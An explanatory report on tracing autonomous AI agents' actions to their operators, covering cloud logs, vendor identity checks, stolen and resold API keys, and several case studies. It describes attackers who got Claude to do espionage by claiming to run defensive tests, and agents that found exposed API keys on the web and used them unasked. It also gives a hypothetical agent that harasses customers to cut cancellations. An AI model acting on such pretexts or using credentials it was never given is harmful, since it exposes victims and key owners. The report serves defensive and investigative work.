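# Tracing Autonomous AI Agents to the People and Organisations That Run Them

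## What does it mean to attribute an AI agent's actions to someone?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and collect information from the web. Criminals use them for fraud and for breaking into computers. Agent attribution means linking an agent's action to the account behind it, and then to its operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and controls its instructions, tools and accounts. The term "operator" is neutral, because some operators intend harm and others have only written a careless instruction.

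In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) believe they are the first to define attributing an AI agent's actions to someone as a separate security problem, but much of what investigators have learned from decades of tracing human hackers also applies.

### The parts of an agent, and who can see them

The parts of a deployed agent usually run in different places. The language model runs on the machines of a vendor, which may be a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or a firm such as Fireworks AI that hosts openly published models. The operator's own program runs elsewhere, often on a rented server. In a loop, it sends the model the task and the latest information, receives the next action, and executes it with one of its tools. The result goes into the next request. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The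 tools may also need credentials, often those of a service account, which is an account made for software rather than a person. One agent can therefore leave records with the model vendor, the company that rents out the server, and every service its tools log in to.

If operators run a model on their own machines, no outside company records its use. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case because, they argue, most capable agents depend on hosted models, including agents that criminals and spies run. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets.

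For the hosted case, Chocron and colleagues describe five parties. The operator builds the agent and holds the account, the agent acts, the vendor hosts the model, and the victim suffers or observes the harm. The fifth party is an "authority", which could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. It has a standing, authenticated relationship with the vendor and can request a search of the vendor's records. They assume no help from the operator or the agent.

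In their model, the vendor's log contains the input, output, time, account and session identifier for each call. A session is one continuous run of model calls under one account. The vendor does not see the operator's server, the tools, or what the program did with the model's answer. If an output instructs the program to fetch a web page, the log looks the same whether the program fetches the page once or ten thousand times.

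The victim has the other half of the evidence. Someone who receives threatening messages, or runs a website under a flood of requests, can record the times, network addresses and sending accounts, but these don't identify the vendor, let alone the session. The vendor could look up the account if it knew which of its many simultaneous sessions to check, but an ordinary complaint gives it little to search for. Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability gap, and they propose to bridge it with planted text that the vendor can later find in its logs. The gap appeared in the 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, where the victim and OpenAI each investigated their own side before connecting their inquiries.

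The same researchers point out that none of this makes agents inherently more anonymous than people. Agents use the same networks, accounts and phone systems as people and leave the same kinds of metadata, and the evidence a human attacker leaves is split in the same way. The researchers consider existing methods sufficient for a single incident. Investigators combine platform records, server logs, payment trails and legal orders until the chain is complete. But the researchers doubt that anyone can do this often enough. Every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, while one operator may run many agents and one task may start several sessions.

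Their evidence on this point is indirect. Submissions to the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. They also cite a projection by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. None of these figures measures harmful acts by agents or failed attempts to trace them. Investigators seem likely to run short of time, but the backlog of software flaws supports this only by analogy.

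### The attribution ladder

"Who did it?" can be a request for quite different things. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, separates the machine an attack came from, the human who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Which of these an investigator needs depends on the purpose: blocking traffic takes only a machine, while punishment takes a good deal more. With agents it helps to divide the climb further, because the vendor's records come in between the machine and the human:

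1. The act, which is what the victim observed.
2. The session or key: the run of model calls behind the act, or the credential the agent used.
3. The account to which that session or key belongs.
4. The natural person who set the agent running.
5. The organisation, if any, for which that person acted.
6. Responsibility, meaning who has to answer for the act.

Even the paper that named the problem is inconsistent about what attribution should identify. Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution in their abstract as linking an interaction to an *account*, but in their introduction the goal is to determine the *operator*. Their method identifies an account, and getting from there to an operator requires other records and usually legal process.

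Lin uses an example to show why answering attribution at one level does not settle it at the next. Somebody attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who had no part in the attack. The attacker, George, is at a keyboard in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. An investigator who stops at the network address will find only Karen. One who traces the attack to George's login must still rule out that somebody stole it, just as the owner of a car that hit a pedestrian may not have been the driver. Even once the investigator is certain that George did it, someone must decide whether to blame George, the gang, Russia, China or Greece. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for any of those countries or for the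 gang, and that choosing between them takes legal and political judgement as well as facts.

The link from a key to an account is normally the strongest, because the vendor issued the key and has a record of the customer. The link from the account to a person is much weaker. A whole team may share the account, a service account has no single human user by design, and a thief with a copied key looks like the customer. Behavioural evidence is also limited. Lin notes that a typing rhythm, like a fingerprint, identifies nobody without a database to compare it with. Without one, an investigator can at most conclude that the same individual was behind two intrusions. Similarly, an agent's recognisable habits may show that two floods of requests came from one program without revealing who runs it.

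Lower levels of attribution, such as identifying the originating machine, do narrow the list of candidates, for example if the machine is in a country where few people have computers or its keyboard is set to a particular language. Lin thinks the kinds of attribution are distinct in concept and often related in practice, which seems right for AI agents as well.

His scheme fits agents badly in one place, because nobody presses the keys. In the older practice, attribution usually begins after investigators have decided that an incident was deliberate, so accidents fall outside it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, makes the same assumption in its official vocabulary. Its *Cyber Threats to Elections* defines attribution as determining the "perpetrators and/or sponsors" of an operation. Chocron and colleagues want to trace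 accidents too. One of their examples is an agent told to reduce customer cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. That agent has an operator whom one can find and warn, but it is doubtful that it has a perpetrator.

Lin discusses a closely related case, in which the leader of a loose organisation states an intention and leaves the rest to subordinates. If one of them then does more than the leader wanted, it is unclear how responsibility is shared among them. An operator who gives an AI agent a broad goal is in a similar position to that leader, except that no court can punish the agent.

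### Clusters before names

Investigators of cyberattacks have had to learn to work with incomplete answers. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe the investigators' task as reducing uncertainty, and object to treating attribution as either solved or unsolvable. Much of the work is recording what is known without claiming to know more.

The Diamond Model is the best-known way to organise evidence about an intrusion. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each event under four headings: the adversary, the infrastructure (servers, addresses, domains), the capability (tools and techniques) and the victim. It expects most of these to be blank at first, and gives each entry its own confidence value. The analyst then pivots from a known feature to others connected with it, for example from a server to the other victims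 it contacted, and groups events that share features. With a runaway agent, an analyst might identify the infrastructure within minutes but not the adversary for weeks.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, builds on this model and has fixed rules for when to name a group. Its analysts start with an activity cluster, a set of events that seem to belong together. They normally want at least two related events and a written reason for joining them, but they do not need to know who is responsible. A cluster becomes a "temporary threat group" when they are confident that a single actor is behind it, normally after at least six months of observation. A permanent name requires high confidence and evidence under all four headings of the diamond. Throughout, analysts grade each source for reliability from A to F and each piece of information for credibility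 from 1 to 6. Contradictory evidence, such as an abrupt change of tools or targets, delays the move to the next stage.

Six months is a long time to wait for someone whose website is down, though Unit 42 allows a faster track when the data are unusually rich. With agents too, an unnamed cluster is useful, because a defender can block it and warn others about it. Naming an actor also doesn't necessarily identify a person. Stinky Libra, one of Unit 42's named actors, is a label for a group.

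Investigators sometimes identify the organisation behind a campaign before they identify the people who carried it out. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a long espionage campaign to a group it called APT1. According to Lin, Mandiant profiled several members without establishing their real names with any certainty, but stated with high confidence that the group belonged with Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant also said it could not exclude the possibility that another secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same kind of work just outside the unit's gates.

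Setting out rival explanations like this guards against accepting the first match. Any actor can reuse infrastructure, buy malicious software or copy a lure, so TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* states that a single technical trace never amounts to attribution, and that several may not either.

Analysts give a confidence level to any conclusion that survives the comparison. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page describes the US intelligence agencies' guide for doing this as a set of best practices with a simple rubric for incomplete or contradictory information. Private firms have adopted the agencies' scale. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence means sound argument, consistent and high-quality reporting from multiple sources, and few gaps, but not certainty. Moderate confidence means the conclusion is plausible and credibly sourced but not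 sufficiently corroborated, and low confidence means it rests on thin or doubtful material. The confidence level describes the evidence, and analysts state the conclusion's probability separately. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* adds that the US rules forbid mixing the two in one sentence. Courts use different standards, from the preponderance of evidence up to proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an analyst's high-confidence finding may still fail in court.

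### An example: the shop and the price monitor

Chocron and colleagues mention a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms someone else's service. In an invented version of this case, a camping gear retailer pays a freelance developer to build an agent that checks a rival shop's tent prices every hour. The developer rents a server in her own name. The retailer gives her an API key from its account with a model vendor, and a company card pays for both. One night the rival's website slows down. The developer's program treats each slow page as a failure and tries again, the retries slow the site further, and by morning it is offline.

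| Who | What they have on record | How far up the ladder it goes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | Times, pages requested, the network address of the sender | The act | Any vendor, account or name |
| The hosting company that rents out the server | Which customer had that address, her contact details, her logins | An account (its own, not the vendor's) and a probable person, the developer | The model calls, and whom she was working for |
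| The model vendor | Inputs with text from the shop's pages, outputs, times, session, key, account | The vendor account, and the retailer as the customer named on it | The flood itself, and who was using the key |
| The payment firm | The cardholder, and charges from the vendor and the hosting company | The organisation that paid | What the purchases were for |

The shop would begin with the network address. Public registers show which hosting company it belongs to, and that company can look up the customer if it kept the logs and did not have many customers sharing the address. If this works, the shop can trace the act to a probable person without involving the vendor. But this route leads to the developer, whereas going through the vendor leads to the retailer. Both answers are correct, but either one alone would be misleading.

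The vendor may have few records of the activity. The retries came from a rule in the developer's program, so thousands of requests to the shop may correspond to a handful of model calls, and a vendor that looked for an unusually busy account that night might find nothing. The card payments help because they connect the hosting account with the vendor account, though a company card can pay for many unrelated things, and people steal cards.

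Several explanations fit the shop's log equally well. The developer may have been working for the retailer, or she may have borrowed its key for her own project. An intruder may have taken over her server. The program may have been an ordinary script without a language model, rather than an agent. The hosting company's login records could help detect an intruder, the vendor's log could indicate whether a model was reading the shop's pages, and a contract between the developer and the retailer could help establish whose project it was. With all this evidence, an investigator might state high confidence that the requests came from that server, moderate confidence that the retailer's price monitor sent them, and low confidence about whether anyone at the retailer knew how the program behaved when a site slowed down. Whether anyone knew matters most for responsibility. To find out, the investigator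 would have to read the developer's instructions and ask people what they knew.

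## How does an API key or service account lead to a person or organisation?

The camping retailer's price monitor used one key, which the vendor had issued to one customer. Agents that work inside a company's cloud systems are harder to trace. Cloud platforms let a program exchange one credential for another, so an agent may act under several identities within a minute. Investigators use the platform's logs to follow an action back to the credential the agent started with. If the agent called a hosted model, the vendor's customer records can connect its API key to whoever opened the account.

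### What one log record holds

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud platform, records requests to its services in a log called CloudTrail. An AWS account is a customer's area of the platform, with its own bill, users and machines. A role within an account is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. The customer decides who may take on each role, and can include people and programs from other AWS accounts.

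A record of one request usually includes these fields:

| Field | What it tells an investigator | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Key identifier | Which credential signed the request (the secret itself stays out of the log) | A thief's requests carry the same identifier |
| Assumed role | Which permissions the caller was using, and in which AWS account | Many people and programs can share a role |
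| Session name | A label for this particular use of the role | The caller often chooses it |
| Source address | The network address the request came from | It may belong to a VPN or to another victim's computer |
| Client software | The program that sent the request, such as the AWS command-line tool | The client supplies this text and can change it |
| Time | The order and spacing of requests | Scripts and agents can look alike |
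| Receiving account | Whose resources the request touched | It identifies the victim only |

The AWS *Incident response guide for AWS CloudTrail investigations* explains how to read such records. In one example, somebody lists a company's storage using a role open to callers from another account, and later deletes a financial report, a customer database and a backup within 13 seconds. The session name is "dev-migration-script", which sounds like a developer's routine work. The investigators compare it with the source address and the company's deployment history, and find that nobody authorised a migration. The even spacing of the deletions and the command-line client suggest a script, but the intruder's name does not appear in the record.

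Fields narrow the search in another of the guide's examples. A session starts in AWS's browser console without a second login factor, and 50 seconds later a prepared script creates servers to mine cryptocurrency. An investigator who sees this would look for a stolen password before looking for a leaked key.

The deletion example attributes a 14-minute gap in CloudTrail entries to the intruder choosing targets and preparing the script. But the storage service's separate log, printed a little further down, shows the intruder copying two of the files during those minutes. CloudTrail leaves out reads and writes of individual stored files unless a customer turns on an extra setting, so a gap in one log is poor evidence that nothing happened.

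### Following a chain of roles

When a caller takes on a role, AWS issues a temporary key, and CloudTrail records who asked for it, for which role, and the new key's identifier. Later requests carry that identifier, so an investigator can work backwards:

1. Take the key identifier from the harmful request.
2. Find the earlier record in which AWS issued that key.
3. See who asked for it. If the caller was already using a role, repeat the search with the caller's own key.
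4. Stop at a credential that did not come from another role, such as a user's long-lived key, a password login, or the identity AWS gives to a server.

If callers from another customer's account can use the role, part of this history is in that customer's logs. AWS advises investigators to check the login records of both accounts, the rule governing who may use the role, and any other sessions that used it around the same time. In practice, the victim can read only its own account's records and has to ask for the rest.

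*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attack on customers of Qubole, a data-processing company. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole to take on roles that customers had created so that the company could work in their systems. The intruder collected configuration data and secrets from several customers. The chain in each customer's log correctly leads to Qubole's account, but this identifies only the supplier whose credentials were used, not the intruder. Only the supplier's records could take the search further. Sentra, a security company, recognised that the attack came through a shared supplier after it noticed similar activity at several of its own customers.

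Sometimes the first credential belongs to a machine. Programs on an AWS server can obtain temporary keys from the platform without a person logging in. The second part of AWS's guide follows an intruder who obtains such keys through a flaw in a web application and uses them to call AI models on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. The records of those calls lead to the victim, the company that owns the server.

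One intruder can also appear as many identities. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an attack on an AWS customer that the security firm Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026), the intruder used 19 identities over 14 sessions, and five of those identities belonged to real users. Treating every name in the log as a suspect would have implicated five innocent people. The intruder's script was in Serbian, which would once have been a modest clue to the writer's background. The clue is weaker now because Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote the script, and a model can write in whatever language the user requests.

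### Elastic's reconstruction of the CyberStrikeAI intrusion

The security company Elastic used CloudTrail to reconstruct a longer intrusion involving CyberStrikeAI, an attack tool that more than one group can use. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* covers eight AWS identities and four accounts over 16 days. An investigator needs evidence linking the eight identities to treat them as one intrusion, for example that one identity was used to obtain the credentials of the next, or that several share an address and unusual client software.

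The burst of requests in the title averages about one every 2.5 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person to type, so software must have sent them. It is also too fast for a language model to have read each result before choosing the next request. More likely, an agent, an ordinary script or a person pressing a key started a ready-made batch. Elastic's conclusion that AI ran the intrusion therefore needs evidence beyond the speed.

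An investigator can use logs like these to establish which identities acted, in which accounts, when and how quickly. Elastic also provides two detection rules and technical indicators that other companies can look for in their own logs. Its summary of the case identifies the tool used but not who operated it, so the summary reaches only the credentials level of the attribution ladder.

### A service account that nobody owns

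Whether a chain reaches a person depends mostly on the credential at its start. If someone logged in through the company's own system, the record contains an employee's name, and the investigator can check whether somebody else had the password. The record for a service account may not contain a name.

Suppose the chain ends at a service account called "report-builder". CloudTrail records thousands of actions by the account each day, and AWS knows which company pays for it. To find a person, the investigator has to search other records for who created the account, who maintains the server where its key was stored, and who last changed the code that uses it. CloudTrail records the creation of accounts and keys, but AWS's standard history covers only 90 days, and a service account may be several years old. The creator may have left the company, or may have been an automated deployment program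 with its own service account, which the investigator would then have to trace too.

The person who created a service account may not be the person who gave its key to an agent. One employee might have created the account for nightly reports in 2023, and another might have given its key to an agent last week. If ten colleagues could read the key from a shared store that kept no record of who did, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them was responsible. They can then trace the key to the organisation but not to a person, though the organisation can still disable it.

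Companies can prevent much of this by recording an owner for each service account and giving every agent its own account. AWS also lets them require a "source identity", a name set at the first step that stays attached through every later change of role. These measures help only if the company sets them up before the incident.

### What a model vendor knows about its customer

The vendor has fewer steps to trace, because the log that Chocron and colleagues describe already records the account. Whether the vendor knows who is behind the account depends on what information the customer had to provide.

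An email address alone is weak evidence of identity, since anyone can open an account under any name. A telephone number costs slightly more to obtain and may lead to a phone company's records. Payment details are usually better, because a bank has checked the cardholder and may have a name and address that the vendor doesn't. Past network addresses can also help, because a customer who now connects through a VPN may have opened the account from an office network. For a large business, the vendor may know only the company and an administrator, while the company knows which team received which key. Outside investigators normally need a legal demand to see any of these records.

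Identity checks using official documents are a newer requirement, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies them to everyone. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025 as a condition for using its advanced models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the current requirements, which differ for businesses and individuals. A business must provide its legal name, address, intended use and official documents, as well as a tax or registration number if OpenAI asks for one. OpenAI may compare these with public registers. An individual must show an original government photo ID and sometimes take a selfie, and may verify only one account or organisation.

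Certain products and models require one check or both. A customer who fails can carry on with whatever access they already had, so plenty of API keys may have no identity document behind them. OpenAI also asks some users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets similar rules. Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this in "a few use cases", during routine checks or when a customer wants certain capabilities. The images stay with Persona, an outside identity-checking company, where Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. According to SC Media's *Anthropic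 updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said in June 2026 that the ID requirement in the company's new privacy policy concerned a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned.

A passed identity check shows that a particular person held a particular document that day, but not who has used the key since. The employee who verified the company may never have seen the agent that later caused trouble.

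The checks also determine who may use the service. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes complaints in October 2026 from users who said Anthropic had blocked them after they verified with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, but Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Two weeks later, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) notes that this rule dates from 2025.

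A passport is a poor test for a rule that depends on a person's employer, because it shows nationality but not employer. ID checks may also make attribution harder. People who expect to fail one, including some with harmless projects, have a reason to buy access from a reseller, and the vendor's records then show the reseller's account instead of theirs.

### How vendors group accounts

An operator who expects a ban will open more than one account. Vendors therefore look for features that accounts share, such as a payment card, a network address, a telephone number, similar prompts, or activity that starts and stops at the same times. This applies the Diamond Model's technique of pivoting to customer records.

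A match between two accounts is stronger evidence of a link when the shared feature is rare. Suppose a vendor has ten million accounts and one in a thousand connects from a certain hosting company. About 10,000 accounts then share that feature by chance. If a second feature is equally rare and independent of the first, the expected number of accounts with both is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or ten. A third such feature reduces the expected number to 0.01, so two accounts that match on all three are almost certainly linked in some way.

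The calculation fails if the features are not independent, and with resold access they aren't. A reseller may pay for all its accounts with the same cards, send their traffic through the same servers and use the same software. Matches on all three then count as only one piece of evidence, because they all result from the accounts sharing a reseller. The reseller's customers may have nothing to do with one another.

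### Anthropic's attribution of mass copying to three Chinese laboratories

This difficulty matters for the largest attribution of accounts that a model vendor has published. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Distillation is the training of a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and developers commonly do it with their own models. The harm was copying rather than an attack on a third party, but the task of tracing accounts to an organisation was the same.

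| Laboratory | Exchanges | Linking evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff; hundreds of accounts of different types |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

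Anthropic claims high confidence in all three cases. It also mentions correlated network addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good grounds for grouping accounts together, but they don't identify who is behind the group. According to the same post, the laboratories obtained access through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. One would expect accounts run by such a service to share payment methods, whoever its customers are. Because one service can run so many accounts, the number of accounts is also a poor guide to how many people were involved.

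Linking a cluster of accounts to a laboratory depends mainly on request metadata, the information sent with a request besides the prompt. If the metadata did point to named researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot, it is much stronger evidence than a shared payment card, and it identifies individuals even though the accounts were registered under false pretences. Anthropic doesn't say which fields matched or how closely. Somebody could have entered a rival's details, or an employee could have been working on a private project, though neither explains millions of well-organised requests very well.

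The timing evidence against MiniMax is weaker on its own, since anyone can read a public product plan. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, but other heavy users might do the same.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Fortune (2026) presented them as Anthropic's allegations. According to Just Security, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. That makes the accusation against DeepSeek more plausible, but it concerns OpenAI's accounts rather than Anthropic's and isn't evidence about the other two companies.

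Anthropic's post describes its evidence but contains no addresses, account records or samples of the metadata, although the company wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". Anthropic says it is sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, which may be able to test the claim against their own logs. Other readers have to rely on a company that competes with the three it accuses and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. This doesn't suggest that the attribution is wrong, but it makes an independent check more important.

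### Anthropic's attribution of an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group

The Claude Code espionage campaign that Chocron and colleagues cite makes an even stronger case for outside checking. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and traced its extent over the next ten days, banning accounts as it found them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored.

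Anthropic estimates in the report that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It bases this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. This is evidence of automation, but it doesn't identify who ran the agents, because a criminal gang in any country could have produced the same pattern.

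The report gives a conclusion about who was responsible but does not explain how it was reached. It cites no network address, domain, payment trail or account detail that connects the accounts to China or to a state, and it does not discuss rival explanations. The choice of targets is consistent with espionage by any of several governments. The session contents were also unreliable evidence of identity, because the attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests.

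An outsider therefore cannot check the attribution or look for the same group in other logs. Being unable to search other logs is the more practical problem. Security companies often publish indicators with their findings, as Elastic did with the CyberStrikeAI intrusion, and a hospital or bank can search for those without trusting the company's attribution. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, so others may have examined some of the evidence privately. It may also have had good reasons to withhold details, since customer records are confidential and publishing the clues would help the attackers avoid leaving them again. But those reasons probably didn't prevent it from saying what kinds of evidence it had, as it did three months later in the distillation cases.

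Anthropic has since applied this sort of label widely. The online catalogue Malpedia lists some three dozen numbered groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic says that the operators it has seen using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites include state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms. A numbered label doesn't name anyone, but "state-sponsored" still attributes the group's activity to a government's backing, which a vendor's account records can rarely establish by themselves.

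## What if the key was stolen, resold or never needed?

A vendor's account record leads to an agent's operator only if the operator was the customer. Thieves run agents on stolen keys, resellers put many customers behind their own accounts, and people who run a model on their own machines need no vendor account. In these cases, the investigator has to rely on records kept by others, who are sometimes criminals.

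### Stolen keys

Sysdig has tracked the trade in stolen AI access since May 2024, when it named the practice "LLMjacking". Its report *LLMjacking* describes the first case, in which intruders got into a system through a known flaw, copied its cloud credentials and used them to target ten hosted model services. The owner of the credentials is billed for such use. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that by September 2024 this could cost a victim over $100,000 a day, and that some thieves were selling access to people banned by vendors or to buyers in sanctioned countries. The person using a stolen key may therefore not be the person who stole it.

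Agents now run on such keys too. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study by the security firm Bitsight of 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. One seller offered MONST3R-AI, a tool that searches for security weaknesses on its own. The buyer pastes stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys into a control panel, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

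If a company that MONST3R-AI had scanned managed to trace the model calls, the vendor's log would identify whoever the key was stolen from. Neither the buyer who chose the targets nor the seller who wrote the tool would appear in it, even under an alias. A buyer with keys from all three vendors could also split one attack among them, leaving only part of it in each vendor's log.

Stolen service accounts mislead in the same way, because the log records the name of a program that belongs to the victim. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, describe agent-driven attacks on Microsoft's Azure cloud in which the intruders used compromised service principals, Azure's equivalent of service accounts.

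The log becomes more useful once the vendor knows about the theft. The vendor can use network address, working hours, client software and subject matter to separate the thief's requests from the customer's, then look for the thief's pattern in requests made with other customers' keys. The customer can also help by explaining where the key was stored. If it leaked from a store with restricted access, there are only a handful of suspects, but anybody could have copied it from a public code repository.

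Owners often have good reason to report a stolen key. *Signing in without actually signing in*, from the login software company Okta, mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one. A thief who spends little may go unnoticed for much longer, and by the time the theft is discovered, the vendor may have deleted the relevant prompts.

### The FBI crime-statistics keys

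Agents can also take other people's keys without being told to steal them. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that searched the open web for exposed API keys and used them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that one of the keys was on an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub. The data were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private FBI database.

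DeGraff also linked the agents to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. They had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, and those requests wrote their FBI queries and one user's key into a log that anyone could read. Anyone who found the log and asked the FBI whose key it was would get the name of a person whose only known involvement was having a key. Later readers of the log could also see the key, so any use of it after it was exposed would be even weaker evidence against its owner.

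The borrowed keys were for a data service, but the agents used separate credentials to call their language models, and the borrowed keys did not hide those. An investigator misled by the credential an agent shows to a website may still find the right operator through the model vendor, if something connects the website's records to the vendor's.

### From stolen Azure keys to named defendants

The best-documented case of tracing a stolen AI key to a person is Microsoft's pursuit of a group it calls Storm-2139. The group sold access to image generators to people, not autonomous agents, but the difficulty was the same because Microsoft's records named the victims whose keys were stolen instead of the people using them.

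According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI Service to make prohibited images. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft concluded that they were stolen but did not know exactly how the thieves had obtained all of them. But its later public account, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), says that the thieves took exposed credentials from public sources.

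The group's customers used a program called de3u, available through a public web page. The program sent their requests to a relay, a server that passes requests on under different credentials, in this case the stolen keys. Azure could therefore see the relay and a victim's key, but not the customer who had typed the prompt. However, the relay kept its own log of events and prompts, and it saved the finished images on a computer at an Amazon address in Virginia. Microsoft could also examine the code repositories and web domains behind the service, which carried their owners' aliases.

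Microsoft keeps Azure OpenAI prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days. Its Digital Crimes Unit did not sue until December 2024, so any July records that the company had not saved separately would have been deleted by then.

Microsoft sued ten "John Does", the placeholder US courts accept for defendants whose names the plaintiff does not yet know. Such a suit lets the plaintiff ask the court to order other companies to hand over records. It also enabled Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, after a federal judge in Virginia authorised the seizure, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

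When the court papers became public in January 2025, members of the group began guessing one another's identities on channels that Microsoft was monitoring. One anonymous post claimed that "Fiz" had accidentally revealed his real first name on two code-hosting sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers, blaming others, and one email named "Drago" as the man the lawyers wanted. Some people also published the lawyers' personal details.

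These tips are poor evidence on their own, because the senders wanted to shift blame and anybody can create a LinkedIn profile. A tip is useful if it can be checked against something the sender could not have arranged, such as a hosting company's payment record. The amended complaint, filed on 27 February 2025, attributes its identifications to "investigation and discovery" and links each alias to particular sites, code or credentials, but it does not set out the records that link the aliases to legal names.

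| Defendant or alias | What Microsoft connects with them | How far it identified them in public |
|---|---|---|
| "Fiz" | The de3u page and code, stolen Azure keys | Arian Yadegarnia, Iran |
| "cg-dot" | A version of the relay for Google's cloud, apparently stolen Google keys | Ricky Yuen, Hong Kong |
| "Drago" | Relay domains, stolen credentials | Alan Krysiak, United Kingdom |
| "Asakuri" | Relay domains, stolen credentials | Phát Phùng Tấn, Vietnam |
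| Doe 2 | Relay software | A person in Illinois whose name Microsoft withheld |
| "Sekrit" | A domain in the relay network | An unnamed person in Austria |
| Does 4–7 | Use of the service to make images of celebrities | Aliases |
| Does 8–10 | Use of the service | Apparent country of residence (Argentina, Paraguay, Denmark) |

Microsoft got much further in tracing the people who ran the infrastructure than in tracing their customers. This makes sense because running a service involves maintaining domains, publishing code and dealing with buyers, all of which leave records, while a customer may visit only once. This is discouraging for tracing agents, since the operator of an agent on a stolen key may well be the customer.

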